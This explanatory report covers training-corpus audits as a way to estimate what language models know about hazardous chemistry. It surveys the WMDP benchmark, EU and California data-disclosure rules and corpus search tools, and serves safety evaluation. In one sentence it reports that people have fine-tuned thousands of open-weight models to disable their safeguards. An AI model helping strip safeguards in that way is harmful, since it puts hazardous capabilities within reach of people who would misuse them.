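# Using training corpus audits to predict and bound what a language model can do

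## What a training corpus audit is and what it is asked to show

A training corpus audit is a systematic examination of a language model's training data, or of records about that data, to answer a question about the model. A typical question is whether the model can give accurate information about hazardous chemistry. Auditors may read the developer's documentation, search the training text for words and phrases, or estimate which documents made the model more likely to give a particular answer.

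There are two ways to find out whether a language model knows chemistry. One is to give it chemistry questions or tasks and mark the results. The other is to look at its training data. If the corpus contains chemistry textbooks and papers, the model probably learned some chemistry, and if it contains nothing of the kind, perhaps the model never did. Both inferences depend on premises that can be false.

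### How a model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and after each error the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside its network. The trained model keeps these weights but has no copy of the corpus to look things up in, though it may be able to recite some passages. An auditor therefore has to infer what the model can do from the text it was trained on.

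Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest. The company Reflection pretrained Beam, its first downloadable model, on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Post-training is all later training, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good outputs. Some developers, including Reflection, use a separate name, midtraining, for a stage just after pretraining in which they train the model on more specialised material such as science and code.

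Auditors have good reason to start with pretraining data, since Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. But the training corpus includes the data from every stage, and the later stages matter more than they used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Reinforcement learning is also awkward to audit, because the model writes much of the text itself. Beam produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks of reinforcement learning, which nobody could have searched in advance.

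### Text, knowledge, capability and willingness

The question "Does the model know hazardous chemistry?" can mean at least four things. It can be about whether the corpus contains text on the subject, or whether the model has the knowledge, so that it gives the right answer without help. It can also be about capability, which is whether the model can complete a task that needs the knowledge, or willingness, which is whether it will do so for someone who asks.

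A model's knowledge of a subject can be a poor guide to how well it performs tasks, how often it refuses requests and how much it helps novices, as Reflection's biology tests of Beam illustrate. On a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, Beam scored 61 percent, the highest of 13 open models, against a reference score of 31 percent for human experts. On a computer-based, multi-step DNA design task, it came eleventh of the same 13, though it passed 82.1 percent of its completed attempts. It refused 64.6 percent of a set of high-risk requests, the second-highest rate in the group. Reflection also gave ten people without a science background five hours with a pre-launch version of Beam to write a laboratory plan, and nine of the ten plans scored zero. That trial is weak evidence because it was tiny and involved no laboratory work.

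A corpus audit examines text, so any conclusion it supports about a model's knowledge, capability or willingness is an inference. The inference to willingness is the least direct, because developers instil refusals mainly in post-training and users can later remove them. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models (models whose weights anyone can download) specifically to disable their safeguards. For such models, an auditor worried about misuse should care mostly about what the model knows and can do.

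### Predictions, lower bounds and upper bounds

Suppose a chemistry test has 100 questions. A prediction is a best estimate that may be too high or too low, such as "given how much chemistry is in its corpus, this model will get about 60 right." A lower bound is a claim that the model can do at least a stated amount. If the model takes the test and gets 60 right, it can get at least 60, leaving luck aside. An upper bound is a claim that the model can do no more than a stated amount, such as "it will never get more than 30 right, however anyone prompts it."

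Direct testing gives good lower bounds on what a model can do but poor upper bounds. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue this in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, using an example from cybersecurity. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a class of software vulnerabilities. When other researchers put the same model inside better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Treating 5 percent as an upper bound would have understated the model's possible success rate by a factor of twenty.

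Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation is a claim about one testing configuration. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the target for elicitation at roughly the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but concedes that further improvement is always possible and that there is no clear stopping point.

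This still allows a qualified upper bound, of the form "no more than this, given that much effort". Barnett and Thiergart accept that for misuse by people, evaluators would in principle only need to be better at elicitation than the attackers, but they doubt that current evaluations meet this standard. Once the weights are public, attackers also have much the same access as evaluators.

Hence the appeal of the corpus. If a model never met the material, then clever prompting should have nothing to bring out.

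### The presence argument

The inference from text to knowledge has three premises:

1. The text is in the corpus.
2. The model learned what the text states.
3. The model can use what it learned.

An auditor can check whether a text is in the corpus by searching for it, as Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) did in *Getting Your Indices in a Row* when they searched the training data of the Swiss Apertus models for a list of chemical terms. Whether a model learned what the text says is less certain. A model is much more likely to retain a fact that appears on thousands of pages than one that appears once among trillions of tokens, although models have sometimes memorised text from a single example. A model that has learned a fact may still be unable to use it. For example, it may answer a question about each step of a procedure but fail to plan the procedure.

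If all three premises were certain, the presence argument would give a lower bound. In practice it usually gives a prediction, because it is hard to show that a model learned something without testing it, and a successful test establishes the lower bound without the argument. The argument is more useful where testing is expensive or impossible, or where an evaluator with limited time must choose what to test.

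### The absence argument

The inference from missing text to missing ability is not simply the presence argument in reverse. Suppose that every model reliably learned everything in its corpus. It still wouldn't follow that a model lacks whatever its corpus lacks, since it might have got there by another route. Closing off the other routes takes four premises:

1. Completeness: the audited data is everything the model learned from.
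2. Recall: the search would have found the relevant text if it were there.
3. No derivation: the model cannot work out the capability from the text that remains.
4. Closed-book use: nobody supplies the missing text at the time of use.

Audits are most often incomplete because outsiders do not have the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes transparency about training data as limited and inconsistent, in part because developers want to protect trade secrets. Audits of published data can also be incomplete. The developers of Apertus published its training data, but the index that Altemir Mariñas and colleagues built covers only 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens. Anyone can also continue training a downloadable model, and an audit of the original corpus then reveals little about what the altered copy has learned.

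The recall of a search is the share of relevant documents that it finds. A search for particular terms can miss paraphrases, misspellings and text in other languages. Relevant text can also appear in documents about other subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier work on data cleaning which found that unwanted material often appears in otherwise harmless documents. An auditor who sorts documents by main topic could easily miss it.

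Derivation is the hardest premise to check because searching the corpus can't settle it. Casper and colleagues list it as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data that a filter has approved, and they add that nobody has a practical theory for predicting capabilities from a corpus's contents. The token-level filtering paper gives some reason for concern, noting that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that was seemingly not in their training data. The models may have derived that knowledge, or the researchers may have missed the text that contained it. An auditor who has only the finished model and an empty search result can't tell which happened.

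A closed-book capability is what a model can do from its weights alone, without documents or search tools. Whether a model is used this way depends more on the circumstances than on the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a model trained without a dangerous capability may still acquire it through online retrieval. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in models trained on filtered data, which did well on biology questions once the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Their partial reply is that a person able to find the passage could have read it without the model. That seems right for single facts, but it is less convincing where the hard part is interpreting the passage or combining it with others.

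The argument is sound only if all four premises are true. If an auditor gives each premise a 90 percent chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all four are true is about 66 percent (0.9 to the fourth power). The premises are probably not independent, since a badly documented corpus is also likely to be badly searched, and the conclusion may be true even if the argument fails. Still, the calculation gives a rough sense of how confident an auditor must be in each premise before calling the result an upper bound.

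The sections that follow test the premises one or two at a time:

| Argument | Premise | Sections that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The text is in the corpus | What data documentation tells an outsider; Searching a corpus for text |
| Presence | The model learned it | How well counts predict what a model knows; Tracing an answer to the documents that caused it |
| Presence | The model can use it | Audits compared with direct tests of the model |
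| Absence | Completeness | What data documentation tells an outsider; Training data that was never disclosed |
| Absence | Recall | Searching a corpus for text; What happens when text is removed before training |
| Absence | No derivation | Transfer: abilities the corpus does not mention; Composition: results that no document states |
| Absence | Closed-book use | What happens when text is removed before training |

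### WMDP, the usual measure of hazardous knowledge

Testing these premises on dangerous subjects requires a way to score what a model knows. The usual choice is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) present in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The benchmark has 3,668 questions in the conference version of the paper and 4,157 in another version. The chemistry part has 408.

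The benchmark uses proxy questions because a public list of dangerous questions and answers would help attackers. Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that is a precursor to, a neighbour of or a component of hazardous knowledge, and removed questions that their experts flagged as sensitive. To check whether scores on the public questions reflect hazardous knowledge, they kept 122 of the removed biology questions private and tested two models on them. Each model scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after the researchers suppressed its hazardous knowledge. This result is encouraging, but it covers only two models and one subject.

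Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 percent on average, and a model that scores near 25 percent has shown no measurable knowledge. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which rearranges to *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. Beam scored 62.4 percent on the chemistry part, so by this simple estimate it knew about half the answers. The models Reflection compared ranged from 58.6 to 78.2 percent.

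Real guesses are not spread evenly across the options, though. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46 percent on the biology part, which the formula would count as knowing 28 percent of the answers. They therefore used a subset of 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a set of 1,076 questions for which the software scores each answer separately, without showing the model the options together.

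Even a clean score measures only knowledge. It doesn't measure willingness to help, because the standard software takes whichever of the letters A to D the model considers most probable as its answer, so the model has no way to refuse. Li and colleagues also warn that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning to combine what it knows into the steps of an attack. They are more confident about low scores, which they think mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. That inference is reasonable, but Barnett and Thiergart's objection to reading test results as upper bounds applies to low scores too. Reflection describes Beam's 62.4 percent as "limited", which makes sense only in comparison with the higher scores of other open models, since the figure is far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

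## What data documentation tells an outsider

An outside auditor who cannot get the training data has to rely on what the developer has written about it, which may be a technical report, a page on the company's website or, since 2025, a legally required summary. These documents are relevant to two premises: that a particular text is in the corpus, and that the audited data is everything the model learned from. A good test of such a document is whether a reader could tell from it if the corpus contained detailed hazardous chemistry or only the safety warnings in a school textbook.

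### Datasheets and open corpora

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that dataset creators publish a standard datasheet with each dataset, as electronics manufacturers do with their components. The creators would explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for.

It is reasonable to ask someone who has collected ten thousand labelled photographs to document them. A web crawl is much harder to document because nobody has read it. Google researchers made the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, by filtering a public crawl of the web, and in 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined what the filters had let through. They found benchmark test questions and text from unexpected sources, and they found that the filters tended to remove text associated with minorities, as Islam and Zaman recount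 in *What Carries Forward?* (2026). Patents were among the unexpected sources. A reader who knew only that C4 was cleaned web text would probably not have guessed that, and chemical patents can be quite detailed.

Some developers, including the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models and the Swiss developers of Apertus, release the corpus itself, so outsiders can search the text directly. Even then, the documentation often lacks detail. Islam and Zaman checked 14 releases with open data and code, and only three, including OLMo 3, adequately documented the mix of domains, meaning the kinds of material in the data. An auditor who wants to know how much chemistry is in an open corpus will generally have to measure it.

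### How much developers disclose

*What Carries Forward?* (October 2026) audits the documentation for 41 model releases with downloadable weights, from 17 families including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Islam and Zaman scored each release on 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining, such as whether the developer discloses the size of the data and how it acquired the data. ChatGPT made a first pass, and both authors then checked every score against the sources. The second author reviewed the existing scores instead of scoring the releases separately, so there is no independent measure of their reliability.

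The 14 releases with open data and code met 16.1 of the 24 criteria on average, and the 27 that offer little beyond the weights met 5.2. Some of that gap follows from the method, since Islam and Zaman used the availability of data and code both to sort the releases and to score them. Among the 27, developers disclosed the size of the data for 23 releases but did not adequately disclose its domains for any. An outsider can typically learn how many tokens the developer used, but not what share of them was about chemistry.

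Later releases do not reliably document their data better than earlier ones. Islam and Zaman compared releases with their predecessors in the same family, and the score fell in 11 of the 24 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score went from 6 to 3 over six releases. Meta's report on the first Llama model listed the data sources and the proportion sampled from each, but its reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 give neither. The Llama 3.1 report does describe in more detail how Meta processed the data, which helped raise the total score from 6 to 8.

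A company's score can fall even if it hasn't withdrawn a document or changed its practice, because Islam and Zaman credited older documentation only where the developer had stated that it still applied. An auditor should probably follow the same rule, because a list of sources for Llama 1 is weak evidence about Llama 3.1.

This audit leaves out closed models and all post-training data. For closed models, the best guide is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition of a survey that scores companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not directly comparable. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made some of the others stricter, and four of the 13 companies were new.

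Scores for training data are low. On average, the 13 companies earned 31 percent of the points for disclosing how they acquired their data and 15 percent for disclosing its properties, which include its size, languages and domains. Eight of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, earned no points for data properties. IBM earned full marks in both categories, which suggests that the others largely choose not to disclose this information.

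A developer could get full marks on the index without disclosing whether its training data includes a collection of specialist chemistry texts. The index asks for the five largest sources of each type of data, such as public datasets or licensed data, and such a collection is unlikely to be among them.

### The European Union's public summary

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. For models already on the market by then, the deadline is August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's fields.

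| Field | What the developer must provide | What a reader can learn about chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Model identification | Names, release date, and any existing model that it modifies | Which other model's data to look into |
| Size and general content | One of three size ranges for text (under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, over 10 trillion), types of content, languages, latest collection date | Perhaps that there is scientific text, but not how much |
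| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset, general description of the rest | A lot, if the reader searches the named datasets |
| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and whether they hold text, images or other media | Nothing |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Possibly a hint |
| Crawled websites | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content | Whether specialist sites are among the larger sources |
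| User data | Whether the developer used it, and from which products | Nothing |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it | Which other models to look into |
| Other sources | A short description | Depends on the description |
| Processing | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and to remove illegal content | Very little |

The template covers every stage of training, including post-training. It does not cover documents that a model retrieves while in use, so an outsider cannot use it to check the closed-book premise, which is that the model answers without retrieving anything.

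The list of named public datasets is the most useful field, because an outsider can often download and search them. But developers only have to name large datasets, meaning those that exceed 3 percent of all the public data of their kind. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, a dataset of 300 billion tokens could go unnamed. So could a collection of ten thousand textbooks, which at 300,000 tokens each would total 3 billion tokens, a hundredth of that size.

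The list of domain names is weak in a different way, since it identifies websites but not individual pages. A large encyclopedia or discussion forum on the list may have thousands of pages about chemistry, and the developer may have kept all of them or very few. Text from a specialist site that is missing from the list may still be in the corpus, either because the site was too small for the top 10 percent or because the text came from a public dataset or a copy on another site. A chemistry publisher's domain on the list is therefore fair evidence that the corpus contains technical chemistry, but not that any of it is hazardous. If no such domain is listed, that is hardly evidence that the corpus lacks technical chemistry.

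In the processing field, developers must describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, but the Commission excludes data selection practices, such as choosing data to increase a model's capability. Much hazardous chemistry is legal to publish, so a developer could filter it out thoroughly or leave all of it in without having to mention either.

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only four public summaries of training content, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although enforcement had not yet begun. They graded the five documents on up to 242 points. Apertus came first, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, and Phi-4 came last, with a D and an F. In answer to the template's question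 about the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information.

These grades measure how well a developer completed the form, not how much a reader can learn about the corpus. Bria AI earned a B+ and an A for a model it trained only on licensed data, which the form asks almost nothing about. The Apertus summary helps an auditor more, mainly because it points to data that anyone can search.

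A summary could in principle support the absence argument if the whole corpus were narrow enough. The summary for Bielik v3, a Polish model, describes data unlikely to contain hazardous chemistry, namely Polish and EU legal and administrative text and some Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. But the developers made Bielik by fine-tuning a model from Mistral, and the template asks developers who modify an existing model to report only the data they used for the modification. Anything the original model learned about chemistry came from a corpus for which Blankvoort and colleagues could find no summary.

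Synthetic data raises the same problem, since it comes from another model with its own training corpus. The developer must name that model if it is on the market, but the reader then needs that model's summary as well, and possibly a third if that model was also trained on synthetic data.

### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026 to generative AI systems that are available to Californians and came out in 2022 or later. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, the developer must post a high-level summary of its datasets that covers twelve items:

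1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, for which ranges are enough
4. the types of data points
5. whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
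9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Most of these items concern property, privacy or dates. The item on cleaning is the most interesting for an auditor because it is broader than its European counterpart. A developer that had filtered out hazardous chemistry would have to disclose that it processed the data and why. It would not have to disclose how it chose what to remove or how much the filter missed, although the absence argument depends on the filter's recall.

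The items on sources and types could also help if developers gave specific answers, but so far they have not. Popular AI reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) that OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A reader can't tell from this whether any one model's corpus contained a chemistry textbook. The law may well permit answers this broad. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, says it is unclear whether a phrase like "a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough.

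xAI is challenging California's law in *xAI v. Bonta*. The company argues that the law forces it to speak about how it builds its model Grok, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets would be an unconstitutional taking of property. California argues that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which the state has more freedom to require. The Knight Institute (2026) supports the state on free-speech grounds, arguing that the public needs accurate information about systems that a few large companies control.

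In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to block the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, partly because it relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force. Popular AI reported that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer at the hearing where the state's power to demand such information ends. The answer matters to auditors because settling the chemistry question would take a law that requires far more detail than AB 2013 does.

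### The case for secrecy, and confidential access

Competition is one of several reasons for developers to disclose little. In its appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified a single trade secret that it would have to publish. This is a good reply for AB 2013, which asks only for a high-level summary, but it would be a weaker defence of the disclosure an auditor needs. The exact mix of sources and the details of the filters would be valuable to a rival for much the same reason as to an auditor. The European Commission, which sought to protect trade secrets in its template, left out the exact mix.

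Wan and colleagues observe that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from being open about their data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Copyright holders can answer that a main purpose of the European summary is to help them enforce their rights. A safety auditor has no stake in that dispute and might accept an arrangement that left it unresolved.

For hazardous chemistry, the most relevant reason to withhold details is security. An exact list of the dangerous documents in a corpus, or of the ones a filter removed, would save an attacker from having to pick them out of billions of others, even if the documents are already public. This is a strong argument against publishing titles but a weak one against publishing totals, because an attacker gains little from learning how many documents in a broad category a corpus contains. The WMDP benchmark similarly kept its most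 sensitive questions private and published only the scores.

Confidential access for regulators could address all three concerns, and Europe has part of such a system. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can check public summaries, ask for corrections and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

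The AI Office may also request the technical documentation that the AI Act requires of developers, with an exception for some open-source models. Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, cleaned and filtered it. This is much closer to what an auditor needs. If a company had tried to remove hazardous chemistry, the AI Office could find out how.

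An outsider reading the documentation would still be relying on the developer's own account. According to the Commission's notice, the AI Office will supervise the public summaries without checking whether a developer used specific content. To settle a question about the corpus's chemistry content, someone would have to search the corpus itself, perhaps on the developer's own computers, and publish only the counts. This seems feasible, since Wan and colleagues credited IBM with giving a third party direct access to its training data, but the public would depend on the quality of the search.

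## Searching a corpus for text

Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so search tools first build an index, a data structure that records where each piece of text occurs. Building the index can take days or weeks, but each query then takes seconds or less. Common index designs differ in how much disk space they need and in what they count as a match. The definition of a match matters more to an auditor because it largely determines how many of the relevant documents a search finds.

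### How the indexes work

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search engine that counts n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words or tokens) of any length. It uses a suffix array. Take the string *aabaca* and number its letters from 0 to 5. A suffix is everything from one letter to the end of the string, so there are six of them. In alphabetical order they are:

| Rank | Suffix | Starts at | Letter before it |
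|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 5 | c |
| 2 | aabaca | 0 | (none) |
| 3 | abaca | 1 | a |
| 4 | aca | 3 | b |
| 5 | baca | 2 | a |
| 6 | ca | 4 | a |

The suffix array is the column of starting positions: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. To count how often *a* occurs, the software finds the first and last suffixes that begin with *a*. These are ranks 1 and 4, so *a* occurs four times. Only one suffix begins with *ab*, so *ab* occurs once, at position 1. Because the suffixes are in alphabetical order, the software can halve the search range at each step. Searching 1.4 trillion tokens takes only about 40 steps.

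Infini-gram needs a lot of disk space. It uses two bytes to store each token and five more for the token's entry in the suffix array. For RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, that comes to about 10 terabytes, and building the index took two days on one large machine.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the space with an FM-index, a structure that biologists often use to search genomes. The index uses the last column of the table, which holds the letter before each suffix, and the software reads the query backwards. To find *ca*, it starts with the suffixes that begin with *a*, which are ranks 1 to 4. Only one of them has a *c* before it, so *ca* occurs once. For a longer query, the software repeats this step with the next letter to the left.

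This column is enough to rebuild the whole text, so the index doesn't need a separate copy. Infini-gram mini stores the column using short codes for common characters and longer codes for rare ones. It also keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and computes the others when needed. The index is less than half the size of the original text, but retrieving a document takes seconds instead of milliseconds.

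Both of these tools find only exact matches. An inverted index is more flexible. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists the documents that contain each word, along with the word's positions in them. To find the phrase "water cycle", the software finds the documents that contain both words and keeps those where the words are next to each other. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) used Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine of this type, in a set of tools for examining ten corpora that total more than 35 terabytes. The Apertus index also uses Elasticsearch.

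Before indexing a page, the Apertus software removes HTML tags, changes capitals to lower case and strips accents, so searches ignore markup, case and accents. Searches can also allow extra words within a phrase, so "climate change" would match "climate and change". Elasticsearch can match misspelled words too. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) reports that in an earlier project on 1.5 terabytes of web text in four languages, most searches took milliseconds and all took less than two seconds.

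| Tool | Text indexed | Size of index | Time for a query | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | 5 trillion tokens | 7 bytes per token | Under 20 milliseconds to count an n-gram | The exact tokens |
| Infini-gram mini | 46 terabytes | 0.44 times the text | 0.4 seconds for a short string, up to 25 seconds for 1,000 characters | The exact characters, including capitals |
| Apertus index | 8.6 trillion tokens | 1.1 to 2.8 times the text | Longer for longer phrases | The same words, or similar ones if the user allows it |

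The computing power needed to search a corpus is no longer much of an obstacle for a developer. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues used less than 0.1 percent of the computing power that went into training Apertus. Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, the public web crawl that many training corpora are drawn from, would take 1,200 days on one machine, or 19 hours on 1,500 machines.

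The choice of index also limits which searches an auditor can run. An auditor looking for hazardous chemistry would often want documents that contain both the name of a substance and a word such as "synthesis". Infini-gram and Elasticsearch can do this search efficiently, but infini-gram mini can't, because it would have to trace every occurrence of both terms back to its position in the original text.

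### Matching a model's output to its training data

An auditor can also start from something the model wrote and look for it in the corpus. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. It has five steps:

1. From each position in the model's response, find the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. Drop runs that lie inside longer ones, cross the end of a sentence, or start or stop in the middle of a word.
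2. Keep the most distinctive runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. The software multiplies together how common each token in the run is, so long runs with rare words get the lowest scores, and it keeps those.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each run.
4. Merge runs that overlap, and passages that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their wording fits the prompt and response.

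The suffix array lets the first step use only one main lookup for each position. Suppose the response contains *abc*, which does not occur in *aabaca*. In the alphabetical list, it would fall between *abaca* and *aca*, and the longest match must be with one of these two neighbours. *Abaca* starts with the same two letters as *abc*, while *aca* shares only the first, so the longest match is *ab*. In a test on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds.

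A match shows that the same words are in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn that it does not show that the document caused the output or supports what the model wrote. In one of their examples, OLMo solves a competition mathematics problem, and one line of its arithmetic appears word for word in the post-training data. The match would be the same whether the model memorised that line or learned the rule from thousands of other examples and applied it.

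The lack of a match is also inconclusive, because a model can paraphrase what it learned. The part of an answer that matters may also be too short to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements in several languages. About 86 percent of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and about 1 percent in its decision. The decision is presumably only a few words long, so its small share is to be expected. The same would be true of a chemistry answer that consists of a single temperature.

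### The chemical search in Apertus

Altemir Mariñas and colleagues used their index to look for text that might help someone make chemical weapons. They chose 17 terms from a book on chemical warfare agents and searched for them in eight languages.

| Language | Documents with a hit |
|---|---|
| English | 2,960,000 |
| German | 580,000 |
| Italian | 230,000 |
| Spanish | 220,000 |
| Portuguese | 220,000 |
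| French | 120,000 |
| Dutch | 120,000 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 40,000 |

The English figure is large in absolute terms, but only roughly one in 1,800 documents has a hit. This share assumes that the English web text contains about 5.3 billion documents, an estimate based on how long it took to index and at what speed. The paper describes its figures both as documents and as hits, so a page with several of the terms may count more than once.

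Most of the hits are for common, well-known chemicals, and most mentions of these have nothing to do with weapons. The rarer terms, which are much more closely tied to chemical weapons, also appear in substantial numbers outside English, so an auditor who searched only the English text would miss relevant documents.

The 2.96 million hits do not show that Apertus knows a lot about chemical weapons, because a hit could be a product listing, a safety leaflet, a news report or a set of instructions, and the count doesn't distinguish between them. The search also missed more than 40 percent of the training tokens, which are not in the index.

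The developers drew the training text from the indexed datasets but did not necessarily use everything in them. The first phase of training used only about 5 trillion of the datasets' 8.6 trillion tokens, although later phases drew on the datasets again. The search can therefore find documents that Apertus did not train on, as well as miss documents that it did, and the total alone does not show how large either error is.

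Someone could reduce the first problem by reading the hits, or having a model read them. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, point out that keyword filters confuse harmful text with educational text, such as medical advice about self-harm. They used GPT-4o to sort pages into "safe", "topical" (neutral discussion of a harmful subject) and "toxic" (text with harmful intent, including instructions). In samples of a million pages from each of three web corpora, 3.4 to 10.6 percent of pages were topical and 2.1 to 4.1 percent were toxic. Chemical weapons were not one of their categories, but I expect the proportion of harmless discussion to be even higher for chemicals with everyday uses.

 

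Their classifier also missed some toxic pages, finding 79 percent of those in a test set of 491 pages. That figure may be too high, because Mendu and colleagues drew most of the test pages from those that an earlier, broader prompt had flagged. Harmful pages that the earlier prompt missed had little chance of entering the test.

### Text that a search misses

The absence argument depends on the recall of the search, which can be low because most things have several names. Table salt can appear as sodium chloride, NaCl, halite or salt, and an exact search for "sodium chloride" misses the rest. Adding "salt" to the search brings in millions of recipes and pages about cryptography, where a salt is a random string.

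*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) measured how much this matters. The researchers used software to label each mention of a person, place or other entity in English Wikipedia (about 3.6 billion tokens) with an identifier unique to that entity. A search for the city of Buffalo therefore also finds indirect mentions such as "the Queen City" and "his hometown", but leaves out the Buffalo Bills football team. They compared searches by label with ordinary text searches for 1,000 entities, using another model to judge whether each passage was about the entity.

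The search by label found more correct passages than text search did for 66 to 80 percent of the entities, depending on the type of text search. Adding alternative names to the text search made it worse overall, because the extra wrong passages outweighed the extra correct ones. Further down the lists of results, the share of correct passages stayed above 97 percent for the search by label, but fell to 84 percent for a text search on the main name and to 27 percent for one that included alternative names and ignored capitals.

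These figures show which method finds more relevant passages, but not what share each one misses. Wikipedia is also unusually easy to label because its editors have already linked many of the names. Labelling it took five days on eight powerful processors. At that rate, labelling the 15.2 trillion tokens of Apertus would take the same processors about 58 years, so it would need a large cluster.

When software converts a scanned book to text, it may read the letter *l* as the digit 1, and an exact search then misses the word. A search that tolerates misspellings can recover it, but may also match the wrong chemical, because chemical names often differ by only a letter or two, as sulfate and sulfite do.

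Computer code is easy to disguise without changing what it does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed item. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it was much worse than another method at ranking the true source first.

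### Evidence from benchmark contamination

Researchers have studied recall most closely in benchmark contamination, where test questions get into the training data and inflate a model's score. Contamination is convenient to study because they know exactly which text to look for. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper in 2020 treated any shared sequence of 13 words or tokens as contamination, and its GPT-4 report in 2023 used shared sequences of 50 characters.

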